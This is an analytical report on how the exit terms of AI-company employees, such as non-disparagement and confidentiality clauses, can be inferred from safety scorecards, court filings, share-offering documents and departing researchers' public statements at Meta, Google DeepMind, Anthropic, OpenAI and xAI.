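In the edition's clearest finding on exit terms, the Future of Life Institute considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement", presumably against Sarah Wynn-Williams. In the same edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had also answered the institute's survey, after being the only American company not to do so in the previous round.

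The index did much less to warn people about Google. Its main recommendations for Google DeepMind don't mention exit terms, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, more than four months before the BBC reported on the lifetime clause. In December 2025, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, had cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress, according to Fortune. He may well have been right, because a whistleblowing policy doesn't have to cover ordinary criticism.

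A scorecard's summary can also make a promise sound broader than it is. In its evidence on reporting culture, the Future of Life Institute (2025) cites Anthropic's "public renouncement" of non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. But Anthropic's current policy still allows such clauses if they exempt safety concerns, and the company never announced a general release. Someone who reads only the scorecard might wrongly conclude that nobody who left Anthropic is still bound.

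In *Call on AI companies*, campaigners asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and pointed out that no major AI developer published data on how well its policy worked.

Published policies help people who want to report something, but they don't show who has promised not to criticise the company. Developers could disclose much of this without naming anyone by publishing how many people signed non-disparagement agreements, how many of those people they have since released, and how many mutual agreements remain. For OpenAI, the number of remaining mutual agreements would matter most. No leading developer appears to publish these figures.

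The latest information about exit terms, which concerns Google's contracts, came from staff and journalists. No scorecard has covered it yet.

### Court exhibits and share-offering documents

Court records are better evidence of what people signed because they can contain the actual wording. xAI's confidentiality agreement became public this way, and more of its terms might emerge from a suit described in Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If xAI asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, it would normally have to produce the agreement the engineer signed.

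An agreement filed as a court exhibit shows what one person signed at one time, and a judge may let the company keep parts of it secret. Outsiders would still need to find out whether other staff signed the same version. Labour-board cases can be more useful because the board may look at what a company offered to everyone it laid off. The 96% figure for Meta came from such a case.

Companies selling shares to the American public must usually file their employee equity plans and main pay agreements with top executives. These may show whether someone can lose shares for breaking a promise made on leaving, or whether an executive's severance depends on not criticising the company. Anthropic's October filing is therefore a good place to look. But an equity plan wouldn't show which former researchers accepted severance in 2023, and executives may have negotiated terms that nobody else was offered.

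### What Alex Turner left out

Former employees' statements can show what they declined to discuss and sometimes why. The reason matters because someone who withholds a remark out of courtesy to another person can publish it if that person agrees, while someone bound by a contract needs the company's permission.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published on July 15, 2026, Alex Turner is unusually open about what the essay leaves out. Turner promises never to quote anyone's private words without permission, and to describe private conversations as little as possible. Otherwise, the essay keeps to Turner's own actions, public information and official communications. Turner says following this rule meant omitting material that would have supported the essay's argument.

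The rule's effect is clearest in Turner's account of a lunch on March 17 with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Turner wanted Dean to use his influence against the Pentagon agreement, and had drafted a plan for a board to review military contracts. The essay discloses that Turner proposed Dean lead the board and that Dean didn't take up the idea. It gives no other details of the conversation and instead refers readers to Dean's public conduct.

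Turner also declines to reproduce the petition that about 250 colleagues signed. Turner had told them that it was "not public" and that they shouldn't share it outside the company. The essay quotes only passages that the *New York Times* had already published. A confidentiality clause would usually allow this too, since it no longer protects information that has become public, but the reason Turner gives is a promise to colleagues. Turner also leaves several people unnamed, including a senior employee credited with working hard to stop the agreement.

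Elsewhere in the essay, Turner publishes the full text of an email to three Google chief executives and a long message from an internal discussion channel. A confidentiality clause covering everything non-public about the company's business would probably forbid both. Turner may have had a narrower clause, or may have thought Google was unlikely to sue over the disclosures. Turner doesn't discuss this in the essay.

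It is harder to tell what limited Turner's account of the military agreement itself. Turner takes the agreement's terms from news reports and guesses at how Google supplies its model to the military, based on how secure government systems usually work. Turner may have known no more than this, or may have known more and kept to what was public, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

Turner's rule mainly protects individuals, whereas a contract would mainly protect Google. The rule is therefore evidence that courtesy can keep a lot out of a departure statement, even when the writer is angry, unemployed and willing to criticise powerful people by name. If the essay had not explained how Turner chose what to leave out, some readers would probably have suspected an NDA. They might have been partly right, because someone who follows a rule of courtesy may also have contractual duties.

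### What other people disclosed on leaving

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 were also willing to criticise the company by name. Mikita Balesni wrote that he believed they had been fired for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. A non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's old one would have barred that accusation, so the remark is some evidence for OpenAI's claim that it no longer uses such clauses, except in mutual agreements. It isn't conclusive, because people fired in a dispute might refuse to sign anything.

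Their statements contain much less about the information behind the dispute. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR but gave him no more details, so some details are missing from his statement because he didn't have them. Chan quotes OpenAI's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic in February, warning publicly about the risks of AI. Jacob Coxon did the same when he left Anthropic in September. These warnings show that people can speak about the technology's dangers after leaving. They are weaker evidence about exit terms, because a general warning about AI may not disparage any particular company or reveal anything confidential.

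Some people explain their criticism more fully in private. In *Career Update*, a 2025 statement about leaving Google DeepMind, Carlini complained that getting research papers approved had become considerably harder. Carlini had given colleagues at Google a longer version, with suggestions for improvement. The public version is evidence that a person could criticise DeepMind's leaders on leaving, but it doesn't establish that Carlini was contractually free to do so.

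Friendly statements are the hardest to interpret. Dean left Google in the summer of 2026 to start a company with colleagues, who wanted "the fun–and the freedom" of a startup, according to a news report quoted in an update to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner approves of the departure because Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons, but acknowledges that no public information connects it to the Pentagon agreement. Dean may just have wanted to start a company. While still at Google, he had publicly supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, so he was evidently willing to take a position his employer had not. That makes it a little less likely that he was afraid to mention an objection, but it doesn't show what he signed.
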